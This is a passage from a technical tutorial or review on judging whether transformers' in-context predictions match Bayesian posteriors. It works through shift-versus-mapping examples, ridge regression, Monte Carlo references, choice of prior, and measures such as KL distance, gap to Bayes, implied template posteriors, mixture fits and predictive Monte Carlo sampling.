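More examples don't always settle the choice between functions. "Copy the first bit" and the majority vote are single functions, so each gives a marginal likelihood of 1 to any set of examples that both fit, and the posterior stays equal to the prior however long the prompt is. Feder and Urbanke describe a less obvious case where two of their source families can both produce any set of nonzero transition probabilities. The correct posterior can then stay divided between the families even with unlimited data, and a network that put all its weight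 on one would be wrong.

### Shifts against all one-to-one mappings

Dalal and colleagues compare shifts modulo 16 with all one-to-one mappings of 16 symbols, and the Bayesian prediction for this setup can be calculated exactly by hand. Half the sequences follow a shift, with all 16 shifts equally likely, and the other half follow a mapping drawn uniformly at random from all $16!$. No input appears twice in a sequence. In the prompt 3→8, 10→15, 14→?, for example, both pairs fit the shift $x + 5$.

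Under the shift template, the first output has probability 1/16, and it fixes the shift. Every later output is then certain, so the marginal likelihood stays at 1/16. Under the larger template, the first output also has probability 1/16. The second output can be any of the 15 symbols not yet used, so the marginal likelihood of two pairs is $\frac1{16}\cdot\frac1{15} = \frac1{240}$.

After one pair the marginal likelihoods are equal, so the posterior of the shifts is still 0.500. The pair tells the Bayesian which shift it would have to be, but nothing about whether it is a shift. After two pairs,

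$$P(\text{shift} \mid D) = \frac{\frac12\cdot\frac1{16}}{\frac12\cdot\frac1{16} + \frac12\cdot\frac1{240}} = \frac{15}{16} = 0.938 .$$

To predict the output for 14, the reference adds two contributions. The shift template puts all its probability on $14 + 5 = 19$, which is 3 modulo 16. The larger template spreads its probability evenly over the 14 unused symbols, and 3 is one of them. So

$$P(3 \mid D) = \frac{15}{16} + \frac1{16}\cdot\frac1{14} = 0.942 .$$

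Each of the other 13 unused symbols gets 0.0045, and symbols 8 and 15 get zero because a one-to-one mapping cannot repeat an output.

| Consistent pairs | Marginal likelihood, shifts | Marginal likelihood, all mappings | Posterior of the shifts | Probability of the shift's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0.500 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/240 | 0.938 | 0.942 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1/3,360 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

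After one pair, the shift's answer has a probability of 0.533 and every other unused symbol has 0.033. Nearly any sensible predictor would answer with the shift at this point, so doing so doesn't show that a model assigns shifts a higher probability than arbitrary mappings. The small transformer that Dalal and colleagues trained on number tokens came within 0.04 of the exact posteriors on average.

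Unlike the ratio of the marginal likelihoods, called the *Bayes factor*, the posterior depends on how common shifts are in training. If only 1% of the training sequences followed shifts, the posterior probability of a shift would be 0.13 after two consistent pairs and 0.68 after three. A model trained on that mixture should usually treat two consistent pairs as a coincidence.

In this example, every consistent pair after the first adds about the same amount of evidence, but that isn't true of all templates. Dalal and colleagues also compared all one-to-one mappings with the mappings that swap symbols in pairs. A first pair a→b has probability 1/15 under swapping, since no symbol maps to itself, and 1/16 under all mappings. A second pair with two new symbols has probability 1/13 under swapping and 1/15 under all mappings. Together these pairs raise the posterior of swapping only from 0.50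 to 0.55. If the third input is b and the output is a, that output has probability 1 under swapping and 1/14 under all mappings, so the posterior rises to 0.95. The reference therefore has to be computed from the actual inputs in order, because the number of examples isn't enough to determine it.

### Linear functions with Gaussian noise

For continuous functions, the standard closed-form case is linear regression. Let $y = w^\top x + \varepsilon$, where the prior draws each weight in $w$ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Stack the example inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the outputs in a vector $\mathbf{y}$. The posterior mean of the weights is

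$$\hat w = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top \mathbf{y},$$

which is the formula for *ridge regression*, a version of least squares that pulls the weights towards zero. The posterior predictive for a new input $x$ is a Gaussian with mean $\hat w^\top x$ and variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2\, x^\top (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} x$. The first part of the variance is noise in the new output, and the second is the remaining uncertainty about the weights.

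A single weight, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and the pairs 1→2 and 2→4 give $X^\top X = 5$ and $X^\top \mathbf{y} = 10$. The estimated slope is $10/5.25 = 1.90$, and the prediction for the input 3 is 5.71, with a standard deviation of 0.82. The line $y = 2x$ passes through both points, but the Bayesian prediction is a little less than 6 because the prior favours small slopes and some of the points' height may be noise. An experimenter who took 6 as the right answer would wrongly record a prediction of 5.71 as an error.

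As the noise shrinks to zero, the prediction approaches 6. When there are fewer examples than weights, this limit is the prediction of the smallest weights that fit the examples. Garg and colleagues' transformers made nearly the same predictions.

### When there is no formula

When the Bayesian prediction has no formula, the simplest solution is to choose a training mixture small enough to enumerate. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter restrict their functions to a finite grid, for instance step functions whose heights vary in increments of 0.02, and sum over all of them. *Universal priors* (2026) builds its mixture from a few randomly generated components so that the exact Bayesian estimator is easy to compute. It keeps only mixtures on which that estimator makes sizeable errors, since otherwise the transformer and the estimator could agree closely just because the problem was easy.

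Symmetry can make enumeration possible for much larger mixtures. In Feder and Urbanke's source with changing labels, there are $16!$ ways, about 21 trillion, to assign 16 labels to the 16 pairs. Many of these assignments differ only in the names of the values within a pair and always give the same predictions. Feder and Urbanke grouped the equivalent assignments and summed over the 259,459,200 groups.

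For one or two continuous parameters, the experimenter can evaluate the integral on a grid. The usual check is to halve the grid spacing, widen the range and see whether the result changes. When Feder and Urbanke did this for 198 sets of counts, the log probabilities changed by less than $10^{-11}$ bits. They also ran the numerical code on cases with a known formula, which catches mistakes that a finer grid would not reveal. The code should add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. A sequence of 1,024 tokens with probability 1/64 each has probability $2^{-6144}$, which a computer's standard number format rounds to zero.

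With many parameters, a grid becomes too large, so Monte Carlo methods estimate the average from random samples instead. The simplest method draws functions from the prior and counts how many fit the examples, but it fails quickly in the shift problem. After three pairs, 1 in 3,360 one-to-one mappings fits, so 100,000 draws yield about 30 matches and a typical error of 18%. After five pairs, only 1 in 524,160 fits, so 100,000 draws would usually yield no matches, and the estimated posterior of the shifts would be exactly 1.

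Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids this waste by moving step by step through functions that are plausible given the examples. But a chain may stay in one region and miss others. Feder and Urbanke used the method for a source with a hidden ranking of 64 tokens. For every sequence, they ran two separate calculations of four chains each. They required the chains to agree and limited the sampling error of each probability to 0.005. They also required the numerical error of the average loss to stay below 1/300 of a bit and below a quarter of the standard error from the choice of test sequences.

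Such strict limits are necessary because the gaps can be around 0.01 bits. Sampling error also introduces a bias, because the logarithm of a noisy estimate is too low on average, by about 0.02 bits for an estimate with an 18% error. If the noisy estimate is the reference's probability for the correct output, this bias makes the reference look worse than it is and the model's gap look smaller or even negative. Feder and Urbanke allow for this bias in their error bounds.

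Simulated prompts allow a more direct check of a marginal likelihood. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) uses the fact that the function that generated a simulated data set is an exact sample from the posterior. An algorithm that moves gradually from the prior to the posterior gives estimates that tend to be too low, and running it in reverse from the exact sample gives estimates that tend to be too high. If the two estimates are close, the true value lies in a narrow range. A handwritten ambiguous prompt has no such sample, so the experimenter can only test the algorithm's settings on similar simulated prompts.

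Where no formula for the Bayesian prediction was available, Panwar and colleagues compared their transformers with a Monte Carlo estimate of it. Where the sampling did not converge, they used strong conventional methods for the comparison instead. In one experiment they used a second transformer, trained on the full range of tasks, in place of the Bayesian predictor. This is practical, but the two transformers could also agree because they share an error.

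### Which prior to use

The derivation from log loss requires the prior to be the distribution that generated the training sequences. If training draws a new function for every sequence, the prior is the full distribution over functions. If training reuses a fixed list, the prior covers only the functions on that list, even if they were originally drawn from a wider distribution.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, computed both references for linear regression. They drew $M$ weight vectors from a Gaussian once and trained only on those, with fresh inputs and noise each time. For the list itself, the posterior mean is a weighted sum,

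$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad \pi_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}\bigl(y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j\bigr)^2\right),$$

so vectors that fit the examples better count for more. This is the *memorising predictor*. For the Gaussian behind the list, the reference is ridge regression, the *generalising predictor*.

The memorising predictor and ridge regression can give very different answers. Suppose the list contains only the slopes 1.5 and 3, and the prompt again contains 1→2 and 2→4 with $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. Nearly all the weight goes to 1.5, so the memorising predictor predicts 4.50 for the input 3, whereas ridge regression predicts 5.71. Comparing a network with the memorising predictor tests whether it has reached the optimum of its training loss, while comparing it with ridge regression tests how well it would handle new functions from the same source, which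 the training loss never directly rewarded. Raventós and colleagues' transformers moved from the first predictor towards the second as the number of training functions grew. The memorising predictor also approaches ridge regression as the list gets longer, so the experimenter should confirm that the two differ on the test prompts before concluding that a network follows one of them.

The training distribution can also change during training. To speed up learning, Dalal and colleagues tried starting with shifts in 95% of the sequences and lowering the share to 50% over 30,000 steps. The final mixture is the natural prior, since the network keeps adjusting to it. But if a network's posterior for the shifts were slightly too high, the early training would be one possible cause.

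For a large language model, the analyst has to guess the prior. If the model's predictions don't match the Bayesian ones, either the model departs from Bayes' rule or the guess is wrong.

Leaving the right candidate out of the prior is a worse mistake than misjudging its probability. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter give the example of a fair coin and a prior that allows only a 30% or a 60% chance of heads. After a few tosses the average prediction is close to 50%, but it then moves towards 60%, which fits the data better than 30% does. With exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds for 60% over 30% are about 800 to 1. A model that correctly predicted 50% throughout would appear to depart further and further from Bayes as the data accumulated, because the reference prediction used a prior that excluded 50%.

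One safeguard against omitting the right candidate is to include a broad template that can fit almost anything, as the set of all one-to-one mappings does in the shift experiment. For the coin, this could be a third candidate that spreads its probability evenly over all chances of heads. Its Occam factor puts it at a disadvantage at first. If all three candidates start equally probable and exactly half the tosses are heads, it is about level with the 60% candidate after 100 tosses and ahead by about 220 to 1 after 400. On a short prompt, therefore, a broad template won't make up for the missing candidate.

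## Reading the preference from the model's predictions

The preference score only measures how often a model gives a candidate's answer. Comparing the model with a Bayesian reference requires the model's probabilities, or its exact outputs if it predicts numbers. Four measurements use these outputs without looking inside the network: the distance to each candidate predictor, the template posterior implied by one probability, the function implied by many answers, and the weighted mix of candidates that best fits the predictions.

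### Distance to each candidate

If a network outputs a number, the simplest comparison is the squared difference between its answer and a candidate's, averaged over prompts $D$ and queries $x$:

$$d(m, a) = \mathbb{E}_{D,\,x}\Big[\big(m(x, D) - a(x, D)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $m$ is the model and $a$ is any procedure that turns examples into a prediction. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) used this distance to compare transformers with textbook methods for learning linear functions of eight inputs. On noiseless examples, a 16-layer network's distance from least squares, scaled by the number of inputs, was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. Other methods matched the network much less closely, especially those that average the outputs of the most similar examples.

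A candidate can also have an adjustable setting, such as how strongly ridge regression pulls the weights towards zero. Akyürek and colleagues compared the network with ridge regression at several strengths when the examples were noisy. The best match was always the strength that Bayes' rule gives for the training distribution, which is the noise variance divided by the prior variance of the weights. This is stronger evidence than a general resemblance to regression, because Bayes' rule fixes the strength in advance.

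The candidate closest to a model's predictions may still be a poor match, so an experimenter should report the distances as well as which candidate came nearest. One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent (one small correction of the weights towards a better fit), but even that method described them poorly. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares.

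If the model outputs probabilities, the KL divergence from the candidate's distribution to the model's replaces the squared difference. After the pairs 1→2 and 2→4, the earlier model gives 6 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.2. Its distance is $\log_2(1/0.7) = 0.51$ bits from $2x$ and $\log_2(1/0.2) = 2.32$ bits from $2^x$, but only 0.16 bits from the posterior predictive, which gives 6 a probability of 0.75 and 8 a probability of 0.25. The model is therefore closer to averaging the two functions than to following either one. The reversed divergence would be infinite for each single function, because $2x$ and $2^x$ each give zero probability to answers to which the model gives positive probability.

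Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, combine the distances to the memorising and generalising predictors into one score:

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{d(m, \text{gen}) - d(m, \text{mem})}{d(\text{gen}, \text{mem})}\right).$$

The score is 0 if the model matches the generalising predictor and 1 if it matches the memorising one. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model is halfway between the two, or that it is equally far from both and resembles neither. The distance to each predictor helps tell these cases apart, which matters because Panwar and colleagues found that networks trained on 128 to 2,048 linear functions agreed with neither predictor. The score can also fall outside the range 0 to 1 if $d$ is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, one of the distances that Wurgaft and colleagues use. For example, if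 there are two possible answers and the generalising predictor gives one of them a probability of 0.5, the memorising predictor 0.6 and the model 0.7, the score is about 2, because the model differs from the generalising predictor in the same direction as the memorising predictor does, but by more.

### The gap to Bayes

For the Bayesian reference, we can also measure how much the model's departures cost in prediction. Feder and Urbanke start with a predictor's *regret*, its expected log loss above that of a predictor that knows the true source. They define the gap to Bayes as the model's regret minus the reference's. The loss of the predictor that knows the source cancels, leaving

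$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x, D)}{q(y \mid x, D)}\right],$$

where $p$ is the reference, $q$ is the model and $y$ is the output that actually came next. The experimenter needs two probabilities per test prompt and doesn't need to know the function behind it.

Some test sequences are harder to predict than others, which raises both losses. Feder and Urbanke therefore subtract one loss from the other on each sequence, then average the differences. They did the same when they compared two networks on tosses of coins that came up heads 20% or 80% of the time. One network had trained only on such coins, and the other on coins with every possible bias. Over 256 predictions, the first network's loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, with a standard error of 0.015. For the two corresponding Bayesian predictors, the difference was 2.290 bits.

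As in the earlier test with only $2x$, the gap can be negative when a test fixes some of the parameters, because the reference still spreads its probability over settings that never occur there. Suppose the prior again contains only the 20% and 80% coins, equally often. Before the first toss, the reference gives heads 0.5 and loses 1 bit whatever happens. A network that gives heads 0.6 has the following expected losses:

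| Test coins | Network's loss | Gap to Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| only 80% heads | 0.85 bits | −0.15 bits |
| only 20% heads | 1.20 bits | +0.20 bits |
| both, equally often | 1.03 bits | +0.03 bits |

The network appears to beat Bayes in the first row because its error happens to suit the coins in the test. For tests like this, the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ on each prompt measures disagreement better, since it doesn't depend on which coins the test contains.

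The size of the gap also doesn't show what the network does instead of following Bayes' rule, but a second reference can help. In the source where 16 labels stand for hidden pairs of values, the Bayesian reference had a regret of 0.038 bits after 1,024 tokens, while two networks with two layers had regrets of 0.143 and 0.134. Feder and Urbanke also calculated a regret of 0.124 bits for a Bayesian predictor that treats the 16 labels as one ordinary Markov chain and ignores the pairs. The small networks did no better than this predictor, but measuring the KL divergence between their predictions and its predictions would be necessary to tell whether they predicted the same things.

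### The template posterior implied by one probability

A distance measures how far the model is from the reference, but not whether it gives too much or too little weight to a template. Sometimes one probability is enough to find that weight. Suppose one template predicts a single answer to the query, and the other gives the same answer probability $u$. A model that averages the two predictions with weights $\pi$ and $1 - \pi$ gives this answer a probability of $p = \pi + (1 - \pi)u$. Solving for the weight gives the implicit template posterior,

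$$\hat\pi = \frac{p - u}{1 - u},$$

which is how Dalal and colleagues calculate it.

In the earlier shift prompt 3→8, 10→15, 14→?, the shift template predicts 3, and the template of all one-to-one mappings gives 3 a probability of $u = 1/14$. If a model gives 3 a probability of 0.90, its implicit posterior for the shifts is

$$\frac{0.90 - 1/14}{1 - 1/14} = 0.89,$$

compared with the Bayesian 0.94 under equal priors. The model gives shifts slightly too little weight.

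The calculation uses only the probability of 3 and assumes that the rest of the distribution also fits a mix of the two templates. In such a mix, each of the other 13 unused symbols would get 0.0077. If the model instead put its remaining 0.10 on 8, which a one-to-one mapping cannot repeat, the formula would still return 0.89, although no mix of the two templates makes that prediction. The other probabilities are therefore worth checking whenever the model provides them. A negative result is also a warning sign, because it means the model gives the shift's answer a lower probability than the larger template does.

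The implicit posterior can show the direction of an error when a difference in uncertainty doesn't. Dalal and colleagues report an average error of 0.92 in this posterior for the network that failed when the symbols changed meaning with every sequence. The Bayesian posterior probability of a shift is close to 1 after a few pairs that fit one, so the network's must have been close to 0. The network had learned that outputs don't repeat, but it treated sequences that followed a shift as arbitrary mappings.

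#### Why the template must predict a single answer

The formula assigns a probability of 1 to the template's own answer. This fails when we compare mappings that swap symbols in pairs with all one-to-one mappings and the query is a new symbol. After one pair among 16 symbols, each possible partner has a probability of 1/13 under swapping and 1/15 under all one-to-one mappings, as calculated earlier. The model's probability for any one partner therefore rises only from 0.067 if it gives swapping no weight to 0.077 if it gives swapping full weight.

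If we replaced the 1 in the denominator with 1/13, we could still solve for the weight, but an error of 0.001 in the model's probability would change the implied posterior by about 0.1. A small error in how the model spreads its predictions within a template would look like a large error in how it weighs the templates. Dalal and colleagues therefore calculate the posterior only when the query is an earlier output, where swapping predicts a single answer. At these positions, the average error for swaps against all mappings was 0.004 with number tokens and 0.003 with renamed symbols.

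The other template must also give some probability to a different answer. In the shift problem, $u$ rises to 1/2 when only two outputs remain unused, and the formula then doubles any error in $p$. When only one remains, both templates predict it with certainty and the formula gives 0/0.

Swaps and three-cycles are the ideal case because no three-cycle can give the swap's answer. This makes $u = 0$, so the model's probability for that answer is already its implicit posterior for swapping. After the earlier examples a→b and d→e, with 12 symbols and equal priors, the Bayesian posterior for swapping is 0.53. The transformers that Dalal and colleagues trained on this comparison had an average posterior error below 0.001.

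### The function implied by many answers

A network trained to output a single number gives no probabilities to invert, but we can ask it about many inputs after the same prompt. For linear functions, Akyürek and colleagues collect the answers $\hat y_i$ to queries $x_i$ and find the weights that fit them best:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \sum_i \big(\hat y_i - w^\top x_i\big)^2 .$$

Each query needs its own copy of the prompt. If the queries and answers accumulated in one long prompt, the model's earlier answers would become new examples.

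If the queries come from a standard Gaussian, the average squared difference between two linear predictors' outputs equals the sum of the squared differences between their weights. Comparing the implied weights therefore gives the same total distance as comparing the predictions, and also shows which input coordinates account for it.

Panwar and colleagues used this method to test whether a transformer averages two templates of linear functions of 10 variables. The first weight was always 3 in one template and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine came from a standard Gaussian. After each prompt, they queried the model at 20 points and solved for the 10 weights from its predictions. The recovered weights were almost identical to the posterior mean of the mixture at every prompt length.

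In this design, the first weight also reveals the template posterior. If the network averages the templates with weights $\beta$ and $1 - \beta$, its first implied weight is $3\beta - 3(1 - \beta)$, so

$$\beta = \frac{\hat w_1 + 3}{6}.$$

An implied weight of 1.5 therefore means that $\beta = 0.75$. The implied weight determines $\beta$ here because the first weight has a known mean in each template. In general, different posteriors can produce the same average prediction, so the answers alone don't determine the posterior.

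The regression returns weights even if the model's answers are not linear, and in that case they describe only the closest linear function. Suppose two models answer four queries as follows:

| Query | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that follows $2x$ | −4 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Model that follows $2x + x^2$ | 0 | −1 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

The slopes agree exactly, but the second model's answers differ from the fitted line by 4, 1, 1 and 4. The squares of these errors add up to 46% of the sum of the model's squared answers.

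To test for linearity, an experimenter can fit the weights on some queries and predict the answers to others. This requires more queries than weights, because 10 weights can exactly fit the answers to any 10 independent queries. Panwar's 20 queries leave 10 answers to check. A quicker test is to query both $x$ and $-x$, since a linear function gives opposite answers, whereas the second model above gives 8 and 0. The queries should come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Otherwise, the network may look nonlinear only because the queries differ from the inputs it was trained on.

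The same idea works for other functions with a known form. In experiments with waves, Panwar and colleagues queried the network across the input range and used a Fourier transform to measure the strength of each frequency in its answers. The functions in this experiment could contain frequencies up to 10. After two examples, all of these frequencies appeared with similar strength. After 21 examples from a function with a maximum frequency of 4, the frequencies above 4 had nearly vanished. Sums of waves up to frequency 10 have 21 coefficients, so testing whether the answers have this form would require more than 21 queries.

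### A weighted mix of candidates

If a model lies between several candidates, we can fit its predictions as a weighted average of theirs. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, choose the weights by solving

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(q - \sum_a w_a\, p_a\Big)^2\right], \qquad w_a \ge 0, \quad \sum_a w_a = 1,$$

where $q$ is the model's prediction and $p_a$ is the prediction of candidate $a$. The fit needs no access to the network's weights, but it does need every candidate's prediction on every test prompt.

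Researchers applied this method to two-layer transformers trained on sequences from a fixed list of Markov chains with 10 states. Two of the four candidate functions average the chains on the list, giving more weight to those that match the sequence so far. One measures the match only by how often each token occurs, and the other by how often each token follows another. The remaining two don't use the list and predict from the sequence alone, one from its token frequencies and the other from its transition frequencies.

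Together, the four candidates matched the networks' predictions almost perfectly. With 64 chains on the list, the largest weight moved during training from the token frequencies in the sequence to its transition frequencies. After about 1,000 training steps, it began moving towards the candidate that matches transitions against the list. In another run, with 128 chains and a different position encoding, the loss on the training chains changed smoothly while the weights shifted from one candidate to another, so these shifts could not have been seen from the loss alone.

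Park and colleagues also tested the weights on data they had not used for the fit. They fitted the weights only on sequences from the training chains, and the weights predicted how the networks' performance on new chains would rise and fall during training. A fit that merely summarised the original sequences would probably have failed this test.

#### When a candidate is missing

The fit returns weights that add up to 1 even if no mix of the candidates describes the model. Suppose that after 1→2 and 2→4, the model gives probability 0.5 to 6, 0.2 to 8 and 0.3 to 7 for the input 3, and the only candidates are $2x$ and $2^x$. The best mix puts 0.65 on $2x$ and 0.35 on $2^x$, but leaves an error of 0.3 on the output 7. The function $(x^2 + x + 2)/2$ fits both pairs and gives 7, so it would be a sensible candidate to add. The experimenter should therefore report the remaining error with the weights,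 and which outputs it falls on.

Wurgaft and colleagues mix only two predictors, one that memorises and one that generalises, and use a theory to predict the weight on each. They exclude the earliest part of training, when other predictors, such as one that always outputs the average, can describe the network better.

A large remaining error can also arise because Park's fit uses the same weights for all sequences, whereas a Bayesian's weights change with the examples. In the shift problem, the posterior for the shifts rises with each consistent pair after the first and drops to 0 as soon as one pair contradicts the shift. A fit with constant weights would describe a network poorly even if the network matched this posterior exactly. It is safer to fit prompts with different amounts of evidence separately, or to fit each prompt on its own if there are enough possible outputs.

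A small error supports the fitted mix only if the error could have been large. If the answer is either 0 or 1 and the two candidates give opposite answers, some mix of them fits any prediction on a single prompt perfectly. The weights are also unreliable if two candidates make nearly the same predictions on the test prompts, because moving weight from one to the other then hardly changes the fit. This happens with the memorising and generalising predictors when the list of training functions is long.

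### Errors that cancel in an average

Experimenters usually average these measurements over many prompts, which can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose function $A$ predicts the answer 1 and function $B$ predicts 0, and the following are the probabilities for $A$'s answer:

| Prompt | Bayesian reference | Model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak evidence for $A$ | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.15 bits |
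| strong evidence for $A$ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.13 bits |
| average | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.14 bits |

On average, the model and the reference prefer $A$ equally, but the model becomes less confident in $A$ as the evidence for $A$ grows. Their average entropies are also the same, because the model gives the same two distributions as the reference but swaps them between the prompts. Even the gap to Bayes is exactly zero if $A$'s answer is correct on both prompts, because the reference then loses 0.74 and 0.32 bits and the model loses the same amounts in the opposite order.

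The KL divergence does reveal the disagreement, because it is calculated on each prompt and can't be negative. An experimenter should likewise subtract the reference's value from the model's on each prompt before averaging. The average difference, 0 in the table, shows whether the model leans towards one function overall. The average absolute difference, 0.2 in the table, shows how far the model typically is from the reference. Dalal and colleagues use absolute errors so that an implicit posterior that is too high at one position can't cancel out one that is too low at another.

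Absolute errors don't cancel when averaged, but the average can still hide a large one. If a model matches the reference on 99 prompts and has a KL divergence of 5 bits on the last, the average is only 0.05 bits. A plot of the model's probability against the reference's, with one point per prompt, is the most informative display. Perfect agreement would put every point on the diagonal. The two prompts in the table would lie on opposite sides of it, and the single bad prompt would stand out.

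### Matching predictions and internal computation

Even a match on every test prompt would not prove that the network calculates a posterior. In Feder and Urbanke's source with two independent chains, the transformer's extra loss was 0.350 bits per token after 1,024 tokens when both chains changed partway through a sequence. The Bayesian calculation predicted 0.345, exactly twice the extra loss it predicted for a change in one chain. But any predictor that treats the two chains separately and in the same way would show this doubling, whether or not it uses Bayes' rule.

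Finding out how a network reaches its predictions requires looking inside it. Akyürek and colleagues trained small additional networks, called probes, to read quantities from a transformer's internal activity. The least-squares weights for the examples became readable around layer 12, and $X^\top \mathbf{y}$, an intermediate quantity in their calculation, around layer 7. Probes did much worse on a transformer trained with one fixed linear function, which did not need to learn the weights from its prompt.

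The order of the layers fits a step-by-step calculation, but a quantity that can be read from the network's internal activity need not influence its answer. Changing part of the input or the internal activity tests that influence more directly. When Dalal and colleagues scrambled or removed the header that gave the order of the renamed symbols, a transformer's error stayed at 1.55 bits, so the transformer was not using the header to make its predictions.

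## Recovering the model's implied prior and posterior by sampling

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example of two very different posteriors with the same mean prediction, using linear functions of two inputs. The prompt contains one pair, the input (1, 1) with the output 1, which fixes the sum of the two weights at about 1 but does not determine their difference. One predictor has a Gaussian prior over the weights, and the other has a *spike-and-slab* prior, which gives each weight a substantial probability of being zero. Both have a posterior mean of (0.5, 0.5), so their mean prediction for the query (1, −1) is 0.

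Under the Gaussian prior, the weights can be any pair that adds up to about 1, and pairs near (0.5, 0.5) are the most probable, so the predictive distribution for the query has a single peak at 0. Under the spike-and-slab prior, one weight is probably close to 1 and the other close to 0, which gives the predictive distribution two peaks, near 1 and −1. A network trained to output a single number would output 0 under either prior. Its squared distance from the two predictors would be the same, and so would the weights implied by its outputs.

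Comparing whole predictive distributions solves this case but can fail in others. For a coin, the predictive distribution is the probability of heads, which equals the posterior mean of the coin's bias. Suppose one predictor has a uniform prior over all biases, and another's prior allows only coins that come up heads 20% or 80% of the time, with equal probability. Before any toss, both give heads a probability of 0.5. After one head, they give 0.67 and 0.68. They differ clearly only after longer runs, such as ten heads in a row, when they give 0.92 and 0.80. The difference between the priors therefore shows in how the predictors respond to further tosses, which an experimenter can have the network generate itself.

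### Predictive Monte Carlo

*Predictive Monte Carlo* is a method from Bayesian statistics. Aswadi and colleagues apply it to what they call Bayes-filtered transformers, meaning transformers trained on sequences from a mixture of tasks. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the network the prompt, draw the next output at random from its predicted probabilities, and add that output to the prompt.
2. Repeat until the sequence is long.
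3. Estimate the hidden parameter from the completed sequence. For a coin, this is the share of heads.
4. Return to the original prompt and start again, many times.

The estimates are approximate samples from the network's implied posterior over the parameter. Starting from an empty prompt gives samples from its implied prior.

A Bayesian could generate tosses in two ways. They could draw a bias from the posterior once and keep tossing a coin with that bias, or draw each toss from the posterior predictive and update after it. Any given sequence of tosses has the same probability under both procedures. Under the first, the share of heads settles at the bias drawn from the posterior, so under the second it must settle at a value that also follows the posterior distribution. With the two priors above and no prompt, the shares from repeated runs would spread evenly between 0 and 1 under one prior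 and gather around 0.2 and 0.8 under the other.

Aswadi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on coins with every bias equally likely and gave it 32 tosses, of which 5 were ones. The exact posterior is Beta(6, 28), with density proportional to $\theta^5(1-\theta)^{27}$, where $\theta$ is the probability of a one. It has mean 0.176 and standard deviation 0.064. They generated 1,000 continuations of 450 tosses each and estimated $\theta$ from each as the fraction of ones in the prompt and continuation together. A continuation with 85 ones, for example, gives $(5 + 85)/482 = 0.187$. The histogram of estimates followed Beta(6, 28) closely, and with an empty prompt it followed the uniform prior.

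Since the continuations are finite, even a perfect Bayesian's estimates would not have quite the right spread. Every completed sequence contains the same 32 original tosses, which pulls the estimates together. With 450 new tosses, their standard deviation would be 0.062 instead of 0.064, which is harmless. With only 32 new tosses, it would be 0.046, and the network would look much more certain than it is. Leaving the prompt out of the estimate would make the spread too wide instead. With 32 new tosses, the standard deviation would be 0.093, because it would include the chance variation of a short run. The fairest comparison is to generate continuations of the same length from the Bayesian reference and apply the same estimator to them.

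Sampling can also measure a preference between templates where a single probability can't. In the comparison of pairwise swaps with all one-to-one mappings of 16 symbols, the probability of any one answer after one pair gave almost no information about the template posterior. An experimenter could instead supply the remaining inputs one at a time, sample the network's output for each, and count how many completed mappings consist only of swaps. A Bayesian with equal priors would produce such mappings 52% of the time. The count should allow for an occasional stray output, because one mistake in 15 draws would make a mapping of swaps look arbitrary.

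### Results for regression, urns and Markov chains

Aswadi and colleagues trained networks on lists of tasks, as Raventós and colleagues had done, and compared the samples with the memorising and generalising posteriors. The method needs probabilities to draw from, so for linear regression they replaced the network's usual single-number output with probabilities over 256 intervals. Because the network predicts only outputs, they also supplied a fresh random input at each step, and then estimated the weights by least squares.

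To compare two sets of samples, they used the *energy distance*,

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert U - V\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert U - U'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert V - V'\rVert ,$$

where $U$ and $U'$ are independent samples from the network's posterior and $V$ and $V'$ are independent samples from the reference's. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. If all of the network's samples were 0.5 and the reference's were half 0.2 and half 0.8, the means would agree, but the energy distance would be $0.6 - 0 - 0.3 = 0.3$.

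With short training lists, the prior samples matched the training list in all three settings. The posterior samples gave these results:

| Training data | Tasks on the list | Prompt and continuation | Prompts from listed tasks | Prompts from new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear functions of 8 inputs | 8 | 8 and 56 pairs | matched the memorising posterior | matched neither posterior |
| draws from urns with 12 colours | 8 | 16 and 239 draws | matched the memorising posterior | similar result |
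| Markov chains with 10 states | 4 | 8 and 400 states | matched it less closely | similar result |

Aswadi and colleagues do not know which of two possible explanations for the mismatch in regression is right. The network may have a coherent posterior on unfamiliar prompts that differs from both references, or its continuations may violate the conditions under which the estimates are samples from any posterior.

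The looser match for Markov chains has more ordinary possible causes. The hidden parameter is a table of 100 transition probabilities, and a continuation of 400 states visits each state only about 40 times. The estimator adds one to every count, so a transition that never occurs in 40 visits gets an estimated probability of 1/50. Aswadi and colleagues suggest that the many parameters make the posterior harder to recover, and that the network is small for the task. Their references also leave out the evidence in each sequence's first state.

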